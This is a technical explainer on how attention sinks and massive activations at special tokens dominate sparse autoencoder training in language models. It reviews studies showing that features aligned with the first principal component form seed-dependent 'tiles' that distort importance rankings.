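# Special tokens, attention sinks and high-norm positions in sparse autoencoder training

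## Sparse autoencoders, special tokens and the origin of very large activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one to break those activations into parts that a person can interpret. Most of this work concerns language models, which split text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and compute a vector of numbers for each token position at each layer. The SAE rebuilds each vector as a sum of a few directions, which it learns from millions of examples. Researchers then study the directions one at a time to find out what text activates each one and how removing it changes the model's output.

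SAE training usually treats all token positions alike, but at a few positions the activation vector is tens or hundreds of times longer than at ordinary positions. These high-norm positions usually hold the first token, a token that marks structure, or a punctuation mark. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on ten language models and found that 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). They attribute this to the high-norm positions. Anyone who trains an SAE therefore has to decide whether to keep these positions and, if so, how to scale the data and score the result.

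### The residual stream and the autoencoder

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps one vector per token position and updates it by addition. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. In the common "pre-norm" design, each block reads a normalized copy of the stream and adds its output to the original:

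$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i)), \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

Here $d$ is the width of the stream (768 in GPT-2, 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B), and the formula omits a learned scale for each coordinate. RMSNorm removes the length of the vector before any block reads it, so a position can have a very large vector without passing very large numbers to the blocks. An SAE that reads the raw stream receives the vector at its full length.

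The SAE itself has two parts. In the version that Delisle and Tan train, the encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of $m$ feature activations $z$, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}[W_{enc}(x - \mu - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}]\big), \qquad \hat{x} = \mu + b_{dec} + Dz$$

The vector $\mu$ is the mean of the training activations, the $b$ terms are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $D$ is a direction of unit length. A feature is one such direction together with its activation, and the whole set is the dictionary. The dictionary has more directions than the stream has coordinates. Delisle and Tan use $m = 4d$, which gives 3,072 features for GPT-2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the hope that only a few features are active on each token, so that a large dictionary can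 still describe each activation briefly.

Training minimizes the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, averaged over tokens. Something must also force most of $z$ to zero, and there are several ways to do it:

- An L1 penalty adds $\beta \sum_j |z_j|$ to the loss, so every unit of feature activation has a price. The unit length of the columns matters here. Without it, training could shrink $z$ and lengthen the columns to escape the penalty.
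- TopK keeps the $k$ largest feature activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. It limits how many features fire but puts no price on how strongly they fire. Delisle and Tan use $k = 64$.
- BatchTopK applies the same limit across a whole batch, so that tokens use $k$ features on average and a single token may use more or fewer.
- JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold. Values above it pass unchanged and values below it become zero.

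The usual score is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. The loss also uses squared error, so if one vector is a hundred times longer than its neighbours and the SAE reconstructs them all with the same relative accuracy, the long one contributes ten thousand times as much error to both measures as each neighbour.

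### Special tokens and chat-template markers

Tokenizers reserve some vocabulary entries for structure. A beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token marks the start of a text, an end-of-sequence (EOS) token marks its end, and padding tokens extend short texts to a common length so the model can process them in one batch.

The first position in a sequence does not always hold a BOS token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers usually prepare pretraining data by joining all documents end to end, with EOS and sometimes BOS tokens at the boundaries, and then cutting the result into chunks of equal length. A chunk can therefore begin with a special token or in the middle of a sentence. Some models, such as Qwen3-4B, have no dedicated start token.

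Chat models also use chat-template markers, which show where each turn starts and ends and whether the system, the user or the assistant is speaking. These markers recur throughout the conversation, whereas a BOS token normally appears once and in the same place.

### Attention sinks and massive activations

An attention block consists of many heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes a query and compares it with the keys of that position and all earlier ones. Softmax converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of those positions' value vectors. An attention sink is a position that receives a large share of the weight regardless of its content.

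Gu and colleagues measured how common attention sinks are. For each head, they averaged the attention to the first token over all queries, and counted the head as having a sink if the average exceeded 0.3. On natural text of 64 tokens, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B had a sink, as did 92% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in GPT2-XL. Replacing the text with random tokens lowered the LLaMA3-8B figure only to 91%, and instruction tuning hardly changed it. Even Pythia-14M, with 14 million parameters, has sinks.

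They also trained small models of about 60 million parameters to see when sinks appear. Under their default settings, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run. A lower learning rate delayed the sinks and made them weaker. With too little training data, the models overfitted and no sink formed. So models learn the sink during effective pretraining, and an untrained transformer does not have it.

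A massive activation is an extremely large value in one coordinate of the residual stream at one position. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, who introduced the term, use a loose criterion: a magnitude above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden state. The coordinates are fixed for a given model. The positions vary more between models:

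- LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2 have massive activations only at the first token.
- LLaMA2-7B has them at the first token and also at the first period or newline.
- Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and LLaMA2-70B have them at the first token, at delimiters such as periods and commas, and at some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of".

LLaMA2-13B is the easiest case to put numbers on. From layer 4 until the last few layers, the first token has a value of about −1,277.5 in coordinate 4743 or 2100 and about −787.8 in the other one, and over 100 sequences these values varied by only about 1%. Those are single coordinates, but they give a lower bound for the length of the vector: $\sqrt{1277.5^2 + 787.8^2}$, or about 1,500. The median magnitude in the same model is 0.4. If the 5,120 coordinates of an ordinary vector followed a bell curve with that median, its length would be about 42, so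 the first token's vector would be some 35 times longer. The same rough calculation for LLaMA2-7B, where the two values are 2,556.8 and −1,507.0 from layer 2 to layer 30, gives a length of nearly 3,000 and a ratio of about 150. (Real activations have heavier tails than a bell curve, so both ratios are probably a little high.)

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether LLaMA2-13B depends on these values. Setting the two massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear raised perplexity (a measure of next-token error) on WikiText from 4.88 to 5,729. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did not raise perplexity. When the massive activations were set to their average over many texts, perplexity stayed at 4.88. The model depends on the large values being present, but they carry almost no information about the particular text, which is why the researchers compare them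 to bias terms.

Massive activations differ from "outlier features", which are coordinates that are large at many tokens. LLaMA2-7B has 10 outlier features and LLaMA2-13B has 25, and none of these is a coordinate where massive activations occur. Dropping a few positions from the training data would remove the massive activations but not the outlier features.

Massive activations and attention sinks occur at the same tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2, and from layer 3 onward most attention goes to the tokens that have them.

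### How a sink forms, step by step

The process begins with the causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The first token has nothing before it, so in every head it attends to itself with a weight of exactly 1. For this token, the attention block (after normalization) reduces to the same matrix in every prompt.

In Llama and Qwen models, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that the fixed matrix steers the first token's vector toward one particular direction, $s$. To check that this depends on position rather than on the token, they placed each vocabulary item at the start of a sequence. In all seven models, more than 98% of the items developed massive activations there (127,956 of 128,256 in Llama 3 8B), but the same items rarely did so later in a sequence. The items that did not develop them at the start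 were mostly characters from rarely used scripts, whose embeddings had hardly changed during training.

An early feed-forward block then responds to $s$. In these models the block computes

$$F(h) = W_{down}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{gate}h) \odot W_{up}h\big)$$

It takes two linear readings of the same input, multiplies them entry by entry and maps the product back to the stream. SiLU is a smooth switch that passes large positive numbers and suppresses large negative ones. The product of two readings grows with the square of the input. For Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues treat SiLU as if it let everything through, and the output in coordinate $k$ becomes a quadratic form $h^\top S_k h$. In the few coordinates that spike, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of $S_k$ dwarfs all others, so that

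$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda_k (s^\top h)^2$$

and $s$ is nearly the same for each of them. An input along $s$ sets off all the spike coordinates together and in fixed proportions, and an input that points elsewhere sets off none. The older measurements fit this. The four largest magnitudes that Sun, Chen and colleagues list for LLaMA2-7B are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. Taken in pairs, as if each pair belonged to one token, they have ratios of 1.69 and 1.68.

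The residual stream carries the spike forward. Later blocks add values two or three orders of magnitude smaller to those coordinates, until one or a few blocks near the end add almost the same numbers with the opposite sign, cancelling the spike. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the spike appears at layer 2 and disappears at layer 31, so if an SAE is trained on a middle layer, its input includes the full spike.

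Before each attention block, RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square, which the spike almost entirely determines. This leaves the spike coordinates at a moderate size (at most $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 in a model of width 4,096) and the others near zero. The attention heads therefore receive almost identical inputs for tokens that differed before the spike, with cosine similarity approaching 1 in Llama 2 7B.

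A nearly constant input gives each head a nearly constant key. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, and those heads develop a sink. Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B the first token's keys and values have much smaller norms than those of other tokens, even though its residual stream vector is very large. The first token receives attention because the angle between its key and the queries is small. Since its value vector has a small norm, a head that attends to the sink adds little to the residual stream.

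Periods and newlines reach the same state differently. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the embeddings of these tokens point almost exactly along the learned scale of an early RMSNorm, so its outputs for them are unusually large. Many early heads then put most of the delimiter's attention on the delimiter itself, whatever came before. This leaves it in effect alone, like the first token, so it undergoes the same fixed transformation and ends up near $s$. Sun, Chen and colleagues had earlier offered a looser explanation, that delimiters mean little and a model loses little by storing a constant there. This is compatible with the mechanism above and would explain why training favours it.

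Repeating a single token throughout a text provides a check, because every position then averages identical vectors and gets the same result as the first position. Gu and colleagues prove, for several common position encodings, that all the copies have the same hidden state and carry massive activations. The attention sink spreads over the copies, and the share of heads with a sink at the first token falls to zero in the Mistral and LLaMA models they tested.

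The choice of special tokens can also change where massive activations appear. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) ran Mistral-7B without a BOS token and found massive activations at the first period but none at the start. With BOS at the start, the activations appeared there and not at the period. With BOS inserted after the period, they appeared at both tokens. Removing BOS from an SAE's training text therefore may not eliminate the high-norm position.

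### Where the accounts of the origin disagree

Researchers agree that an early feed-forward block is crucial to producing very large activations. In 2024, Oh and colleagues traced the effect to a small set of weights in that block. When they zeroed the five rows of $W_{gate}$ and $W_{up}$ that respond most strongly to BOS in layer 2 of Llama-3-8B, about 0.0005% of the model's parameters, average perplexity on three datasets rose from 8.2 to 122.7. When they kept those five rows and zeroed all the others in the two matrices, it rose only to 21.0. Three accounts from 2026 differ on what inside or around the block matters.

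Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, identify one "Massive Emergence Layer" per model and attribute the massive activation to two parts of it acting together. The RMSNorm before the feed-forward block enlarges the coordinates in which the first token is already strong, and the feed-forward weights amplify the result. When they removed that RMSNorm from Qwen3-4B, the massive activation remained but was much smaller. When they removed the feed-forward block, large values still appeared in the middle layers and then faded. This second result partly conflicts with the title, because other layers can evidently produce large values too, though only temporarily.

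Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the cause of massive activations to a single coordinate of the block's input, which is coordinate 894 in Llama-3.2-1B. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 in that coordinate and values below 2 in all others, while the other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in coordinate 894. When they fed the block random vectors with the largest entry swapped into coordinate 894, it produced massive activations. Swapping that entry into coordinate 0 or 1742 produced none.

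Mao and colleagues also tested the assumption that SiLU lets everything through. If it does, the signals before and after SiLU should have a cosine similarity and a ratio of lengths both near 1. Llama-2-7B, the model that Sun, Canziani and colleagues analysed in detail, came close with 0.97 and 0.81, but Qwen2.5-1.5B had only 0.23 and 0.16. Mao and colleagues conclude that the assumption roughly holds in one of their six models. Their own derivation does not need it. As the gating coordinate $x$ grows, SiLU passes some entries and shuts off the rest, and the output still approaches $x^2$ times a fixed vector. Their criticism therefore undermines the claim that nearly all of the block's internal signal gets through, but not the quadratic growth.

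The single-coordinate account also has a weakness. Mao and colleagues overwrote coordinate 894 for the first token in ten sentences and measured the average share of attention that this token received in the next block. The share fell from 0.89 to about 0.46 when they set the coordinate to −7.5 or lower, but it stayed near 0.89 for every setting above −2.5, which includes all the values that ordinary tokens had in the example. If coordinate 894 alone made the difference, an ordinary value should have turned the first token into an ordinary token, so the token's other coordinates must also contribute.

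Papers also disagree about the layer where very large activations emerge in Llama models. Shi and colleagues put it at layer 6 in Llama-3.1-8B, and Oh and colleagues put it at layer 2 in Llama-3-8B. Mao and colleagues find the responsible block in the second layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The disagreement may come entirely from different criteria, since Mao and colleagues look for a feed-forward output above 100, whereas Shi and colleagues look for the layer where the amplification peaks. The accounts agree for the Qwen models, and both Shi and colleagues and Sun, Canziani and colleagues report layer 7 for Qwen3-8B. Anyone training an SAE on an early layer of a Llama model should measure the norms there rather than rely on a published layer number.

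A larger disagreement concerns cause and effect. Shi and colleagues argue that sinks follow from massive activations and that softmax is not to blame. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens with one design choice changed at a time, and their results contradict this as a general claim:

| Training setup | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
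|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| The same, with input normalization only on queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| Elementwise squashing in place of normalization | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

Sinks persist when massive activations shrink to a fraction of their size, and in the last row most of the sinks disappear even though the activations grow tenfold. Shi and colleagues studied finished models of the standard design, and they may still be right about the causal path inside those. But the massive activations are what matter for SAE training, and an attention map is an unreliable way to find them.

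### What the sink does: the no-op hypothesis

Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing. According to the no-op hypothesis, when no earlier token has anything useful for a head, the head puts its weight on a sink, a position whose value vector has a small norm, and this leaves the residual stream almost unchanged.

The best evidence for the no-op explanation comes from models whose heads have another way to output almost nothing. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, in which the weights need not sum to 1, and found no sinks in models of up to 1 billion parameters. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that sinks nearly vanish, without raising perplexity, if each head has a gate that can reduce its output depending on the current token. The short value vectors are also consistent with this explanation. The last row of the table suggests when the no-op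 is useful. It has been interpreted as a sign that sinks help heads to ignore distant text and concentrate on nearby words, which matters less if training never scores predictions from short contexts.

Calling attention to these tokens a "no-op" is still only an approximation. Sun, Chen and colleagues hold that it adds a small constant bias to the output. Shi and colleagues masked coordinates of what the attention blocks read from the first token in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. Masking a tenth of the coordinates barely changed average accuracy on five benchmarks (64.4% to 64.9%), but masking all of them lowered it to 37.9%, so the model does need something at that position. Fine-tuning with the full mask in place brought accuracy back to 62.2%, which suggests that other parts of the network can largely compensate. These experiments, all on whole models, make it likely that heads use sinks because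 they have no other way to switch off, but they do not establish that any single head had nothing to contribute when it attended to the sink.

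## What high-norm positions do to a dictionary trained on them

Suppose that 99 of every 100 tokens have activation vectors of length 1 and the other has a vector of length 40. Averaged over all tokens, the long vector contributes 16 to the squared norm (1,600/100), and the ordinary vectors together contribute 0.99. The long vector therefore accounts for 94% of the total squared norm, and for 94% of the loss of an SAE that outputs zero. Even once the SAE captures 99% of the long vector's squared length, the missing 1% adds 0.16 to the loss, which is more than the SAE would add by missing 10% of the squared length of every ordinary vector (0.099).

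The share depends on how often the high-norm vectors occur. At one token in 2,000, the same vector would account for 0.8 of 1.8 units, or 44%. The share therefore depends on context length when the high-norm position is the first one. For Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan measured a PC1 share of 88% on chunks of 128 tokens and 33% on contexts of 2,049 tokens. Most of their other experiments use texts of at most 128 tokens, where the effect is close to its strongest.

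The long vectors no longer dominate the loss by the end of training. In the finished GPT-2 SAEs, high-norm tokens made up 1.4% of the test tokens and contributed less than 1% of the squared error outside PC1, and error along PC1 was negligible. The SAEs fitted the long vectors better, in absolute terms, than the short ones (a mean squared error of 247 against 576). In Qwen-2.5-7B the fit was worse, and the 1.9% of tokens with high norms still accounted for about a quarter of the error. The more lasting effect is on the features that an SAE uses to fit the long vectors, because these features depend on the random seed.

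### Why squared error leaves the features undetermined

Consider only the part of an activation that lies along PC1, $x = av$, where $v$ is a unit vector and $a = 100$. One feature that points along $v$ can rebuild it exactly. So can two features that tilt away from $v$ in opposite directions:

$$d_1 = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_2 = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$$

Here $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $v$. Each feature needs an activation of $a/(2\cos\theta)$. At an angle of 60 degrees this is 100, and the sum is

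$$100\,d_1 + 100\,d_2 = (50v + 86.6u) + (50v - 86.6u) = 100v$$

The sideways parts cancel and the error is zero.

Nothing in the loss determines $u$, and in GPT-2 there are 767 dimensions perpendicular to PC1. A second SAE could use a different vector $u'$, perpendicular to both $v$ and $u$. Each of its features would then have a cosine of $\cos^2 60° = 0.25$ with each feature of the first SAE. Delisle and Tan count a feature as shared between two SAEs if its direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with some feature in the other one, so these two SAEs would share nothing, although both rebuild $x$ perfectly. They prove the general statement for any TopK SAE that may use two or more features per token: infinitely many such SAEs rebuild the signal exactly, and for any cosine threshold above zero, two of them have no features that match. TopK does not favour the single aligned feature, because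 the tilted pair also fits within the budget. (A penalty on activation size would favour it, since the pair needs 200 units of activation and the single feature only 100.)

Removing one feature of the pair leaves a squared error of $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)$, which is 10,000 in the example. Of this, 2,500 lies along PC1 and 7,500 lies along $u$, a direction in which the original activation had no component. Removing both features also leaves an error of 10,000, but all of it lies along PC1. The error from removing one feature grows as the features tilt further from PC1. If the squared cosine between each feature and PC1 is only 0.01, an angle of about 84 degrees, each feature needs an activation of 500, and removing one leaves an error of 250,000, of which 99% lies outside PC1.

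The proof considers only PC1. Real activations contain much more, and an SAE that used one feature for PC1 instead of many would have more features left for the rest. The proof therefore shows that squared error permits arbitrary features, but only experiments can show whether training produces them.

### Tiles

Delisle and Tan looked for such features in all ten models: GPT-2, four Pythia models, two Llama 3.1 models, two Gemma 2 models and Qwen-2.5-7B. They trained TopK SAEs ($k = 64$) on middle-block activations from 5 million tokens of WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. For most models, they trained five SAEs that differed only in their seed, which sets the initial weights and data order. They then sorted the features by alignment, the squared cosine between a feature's direction and PC1.

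Features with an alignment below 0.01 recurred across seeds about as often as the whole dictionary. Features in a band above that (above 0.03 in seven of the models) almost never recurred, with sharing rates between 0 and 2.6%. Delisle and Tan call them tiles because together they cover PC1. Each model had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of the features that fired regularly. At alignments of 0.6 and above, a few dictionaries had a "canonical" feature that captured most of PC1 by itself and recurred in every run. Four of the ten had one, Gemma-2-2B had two, and the other five had none.

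Training probably ends up with many tiles because of how it begins. A random direction in 768 dimensions has an average squared cosine of 1/768 with PC1, so no feature starts out near it. The encoder starts as a copy of the decoder, so at a high-norm token TopK selects the 64 features that align most closely with that token's vector, and these differ between seeds. The gradient then pulls all 64 toward PC1 at once.

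Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 results fit this explanation. The median number of tiles was 65 at the standard width, 65.5 at half the width and 64 at double the width, so it does not depend on how many features are available. The median fell to 35 with $k = 32$ but rose only to 70.5 with $k = 128$, so it does not keep rising in step with $k$. When they initialized a single feature along PC1 and changed nothing else, the median fell from 65 to one.

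Most of the SAE's active features at high-norm tokens are tiles. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active features at such a token had an alignment of at least 0.01 with PC1, which left roughly one to represent everything that distinguishes the token from other high-norm tokens. At ordinary tokens, 3 of the 64 were aligned with PC1 in GPT-2, 1 in Pythia-1.4B and 27 in Qwen-2.5-7B. This increases reconstruction error. When Delisle and Tan trained on activations without PC1, the error outside PC1 at ordinary tokens fell by 15% in Qwen-2.5-7B, 2% in GPT-2 and 1% in Pythia-1.4B.

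Tiles are only partly arbitrary. For each model, Delisle and Tan took the features that lean toward PC1 more than five times as much as the median feature, and compared the subspaces they span in different runs. The overlap exceeded chance in every model, by a wide margin in Qwen-2.5-7B (0.36 against 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1) and a small one in GPT-2 (0.68 against 0.59). They also retrained only these features from 40 random starts across eight models, and no restart came within 1% of the original reconstruction error. So the exact equivalence in the proof does not carry over to real data. Presumably the sideways parts of the tiles also help reconstruct other content, which makes some arrangements better than others.

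### The inversion among important features

Researchers often rank features by importance and study those at the top. The usual procedure is to run the language model with an activation replaced by its SAE reconstruction, set one feature to zero, and measure how much the next-token loss rises. One would expect features with a large effect to recur across seeds more often than others. In most of the models that Delisle and Tan tested, the 50 highest-ranked features recurred less often:

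| Model | PC1 share | Sharing, whole dictionary | Sharing, top 50 | Sharing, top 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 62.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 73.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 69.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 62.4% | 4.0% | 71.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 49.0% | 13.0% | 63.8% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 47.0% | 47.5% | 62.3% |
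| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 84.4% |

In the five worst models, 4 to 13% of the 50 most important features recurred, compared with 47 to 63% of the whole dictionary. This low recurrence was confined to the very top of the ranking. The top 300 features recurred more often than the dictionary as a whole, and importance and recurrence had a weak positive correlation across all features (0.11 to 0.19).

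Tiles cause most of this. Their share of the total importance is 2 to 66 times their share of the features, with the lowest values in the two Gemma models. This may be because, as in the two-feature example, removing one tile exposes the sideways parts of the others. To test this, Delisle and Tan split each top-50 feature's contribution into a part along PC1 and a sideways part perpendicular to it, and removed each part separately. Removing only the sideways parts, one feature at a time, caused 92% of the full damage in Qwen-2.5-7B, 97.5% in GPT-2 and 88% in Pythia-1.4B, even though it left the reconstruction of PC1 intact.

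The example also predicts that removing all the features together will shift the damage to PC1, because no perpendicular parts are then left over. This happened in Qwen-2.5-7B. When the same 50 features were removed together, removing only their parts along PC1 raised the loss by 4.43 nats per prediction, and removing only their perpendicular parts raised it by 1.98. When the features were removed one at a time, the increases summed to 0.28 for the PC1 parts and 5.07 for the perpendicular parts. For each model's PC1-leaning features, Delisle and Tan also divided the total of the perpendicular parts' squared lengths by the squared length of their sum. The ratio was 457 in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the perpendicular parts almost completely cancel, and 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B. Random sets of features gave ratios just below 1.

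### How far the inversion extends

Across the ten models, top-50 sharing falls as PC1's share of the variance rises (correlation −0.93). Ten models from five families are a small sample, so a comparison within one model is more convincing. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounts for 93 to 94% of the variance at blocks 3 and 12, where top-50 sharing was 14% and 8%. At the final block, where the massive activations are gone and PC1 accounts for 11%, top-50 sharing was 96%.

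Llama 3.1 does not fit the trend well. PC1 dominates Llama-3.1-8B as much as it does GPT-2, yet 39.5% of the top 50 features recurred. In the 70-billion-parameter version, 38% of the top 50 recurred, against 56% of the whole dictionary. Delisle and Tan explain that Llama's large activations occur at the BOS token, so its tiles fire almost only there and account for less of the total importance. In the 8B model they counted 62 such features, of which 3% recurred. But position alone cannot be the reason, because GPT-2 also has massive activations only at the first token and shows the full inversion. It might matter that the BOS token gives Llama the same first vector in every text, whereas GPT-2's first token varies.

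The two Gemma 2 models do not show the inversion when features are ranked by the effect of removing them. But when Delisle and Tan ranked features by the product of activation and gradient, an approximation that takes less compute, top-50 sharing fell to 45.5% in Gemma-2-2B and 16% in Gemma-2-9B, below the rate for the whole dictionary in both. Taking PC1 out before training raised the Gemma-2-9B figure only to 46.5%, so something besides PC1 must also put seed-dependent features at the top in that model.

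How a feature is removed matters in the other models too. Setting a tile to zero breaks the cancellation completely, which may never happen when the model runs normally. Delisle and Tan therefore tried replacing each active value with another positive value drawn from the same feature's activations, so that a tile keeps roughly its usual size and still offsets most of its partners. Under this rule, top-50 sharing was 83% in GPT-2 and 96.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. Only Pythia-1.4B (27.5%) and Pythia-6.9B (51.5%) remained clearly below the other features in the comparison, which recurred at 65% and 69%. Tiles remain seed-dependent under any ranking, but in most models their place at the top depends on setting them to zero, which is unusually destructive because it breaks the cancellation.

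In GPT-2, the damage mostly affects one prediction per text. When Delisle and Tan ranked the features of the same dictionaries using only the loss after the first position, top-50 sharing rose from 5.5% to 70%. Anyone who leaves out the first position when ranking features in GPT-2 would hardly notice the tiles.

### Seed dependence without high-norm positions

Dictionaries trained without the high-norm signal still differ between runs. When Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from the training activations, 32 to 56% of the features, depending on the model, had no match in another run. Removing PC1 slightly lowered the share of matched features in GPT-2 (from 47% to 44%) and the Pythia models, and raised it by 2 to 4 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and the two Gemma models. The only large change was in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the share rose from 48% to 61%.

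Earlier work had found the same instability where massive activations should matter little. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained nine TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth feed-forward block in Pythia-160M. Their rule for counting a feature as shared was stricter than Delisle and Tan's. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. By this rule, two SAEs shared 42% of their features, and about 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight. For an SAE with 131,000 features on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, the sharing rate was only 30%.

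A feed-forward block in the middle of the network adds little to the spike that an earlier block wrote, so the SAE on Pythia's sixth block probably never had a large constant signal to tile. Its instability must then come mainly from something else, and Paulo and Belrose attribute it to the many local optima of the SAE loss. They also found that wider dictionaries and a larger $k$ lower the overlap, while longer training raises it. Overlap rates from papers with different settings are therefore hard to compare, and Delisle and Tan's narrow dictionaries probably make SAEs look more reproducible than wide ones would be. Features without a match were often easy to interpret, so a feature that fails to recur isn't necessarily meaningless.

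Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about importance. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features and $k = 64$ on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, and estimated how often each feature reappears in the other 95 runs. They call features that reappear in at least 95% of runs stable and those that reappear in at most 5% unstable. They then removed random samples of each group and measured the effect on reconstruction and next-token loss. They removed four times as many unstable features because these fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44%). Removing stable features still had a much larger effect on both measures.

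The model and the value of $k$ are the same as in Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 experiments, and the layer is nearly the same, so sampling probably explains most of the contrast. If the number of tiles stays near 65 at this width too, tiles make up 0.4% of the dictionary, and a random sample of unstable features contains few of them. The typical unstable feature is minor. In Gerasimov and colleagues' automatic descriptions, 39% of those for unstable features mention a substring, compared with 11% for stable features. Their finding describes the typical feature, while the inversion concerns a few dozen exceptional ones. The weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence that Delisle and Tan found across whole dictionaries is consistent with both.

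The two papers agree more closely on geometry. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of unstable features concentrate in fewer dimensions than those of stable ones (an effective dimension of 59 to 65% of the stream's width, against about 80%). Unstable features span similar subspaces from seed to seed, even though the features themselves differ. In synthetic data with known low-dimensional structure, SAEs likewise recovered the subspace but not the individual directions. PC1 is an extreme case, a one-dimensional subspace that every SAE reconstructs almost perfectly, each with its own set of features.

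### Are features aligned with PC1 artifacts?

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue that dense features, which SAE researchers had suspected of being training artifacts, come from the activations themselves. They define dense features as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens. In their main test, they trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense features from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed a subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features, dense features appeared as before. Dense features also persisted with longer training.

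They also found that dense features tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. For feature $i$ with encoder direction $e_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, they compute the score

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

which approaches 1 when another feature is nearly opposite in both. Most features that fire on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. Since feature activations cannot be negative, an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can take either sign, and an opposite pair does this without any sideways parts. One pair in each SAE reconstructs most of PC1, with cosines above 0.75, and neither a different dictionary size nor a different sparsity removes it.

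This evidence and the evidence about tiles conflict less than the title suggests. The retraining test shows that the activations contain a signal that makes SAEs learn dense features. It does not show that the individual features are the right units for describing that signal, because tiles also disappeared when Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from GPT-2's activations and retrained. A comparison across seeds can test whether the individual features are the right units, and tiles fail it. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues note in their limitations that dense features may span the model's true directions without lining up with them.

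They give evidence about individual features for several of their classes. Some features track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and removing one feature changes how uncertain the model's predictions are. They give no comparable evidence for the pair along PC1, and describe such features as "generally not immediately interpretable". They could explain fewer than half of all dense features.

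The two papers also examine partly different features. Most of the work on dense features uses Gemma Scope, Google's published SAEs for Gemma 2, and the inversion is absent in the Gemma 2 family. Delisle and Tan found two canonical features in Gemma-2-2B, which may be such an opposite pair. Tiles are also not always dense. Based on the firing counts for GPT-2, a feature with an alignment of at least 0.01 fires on 5 or 6% of tokens on average, below the 10% threshold. The same calculation gives about 26% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

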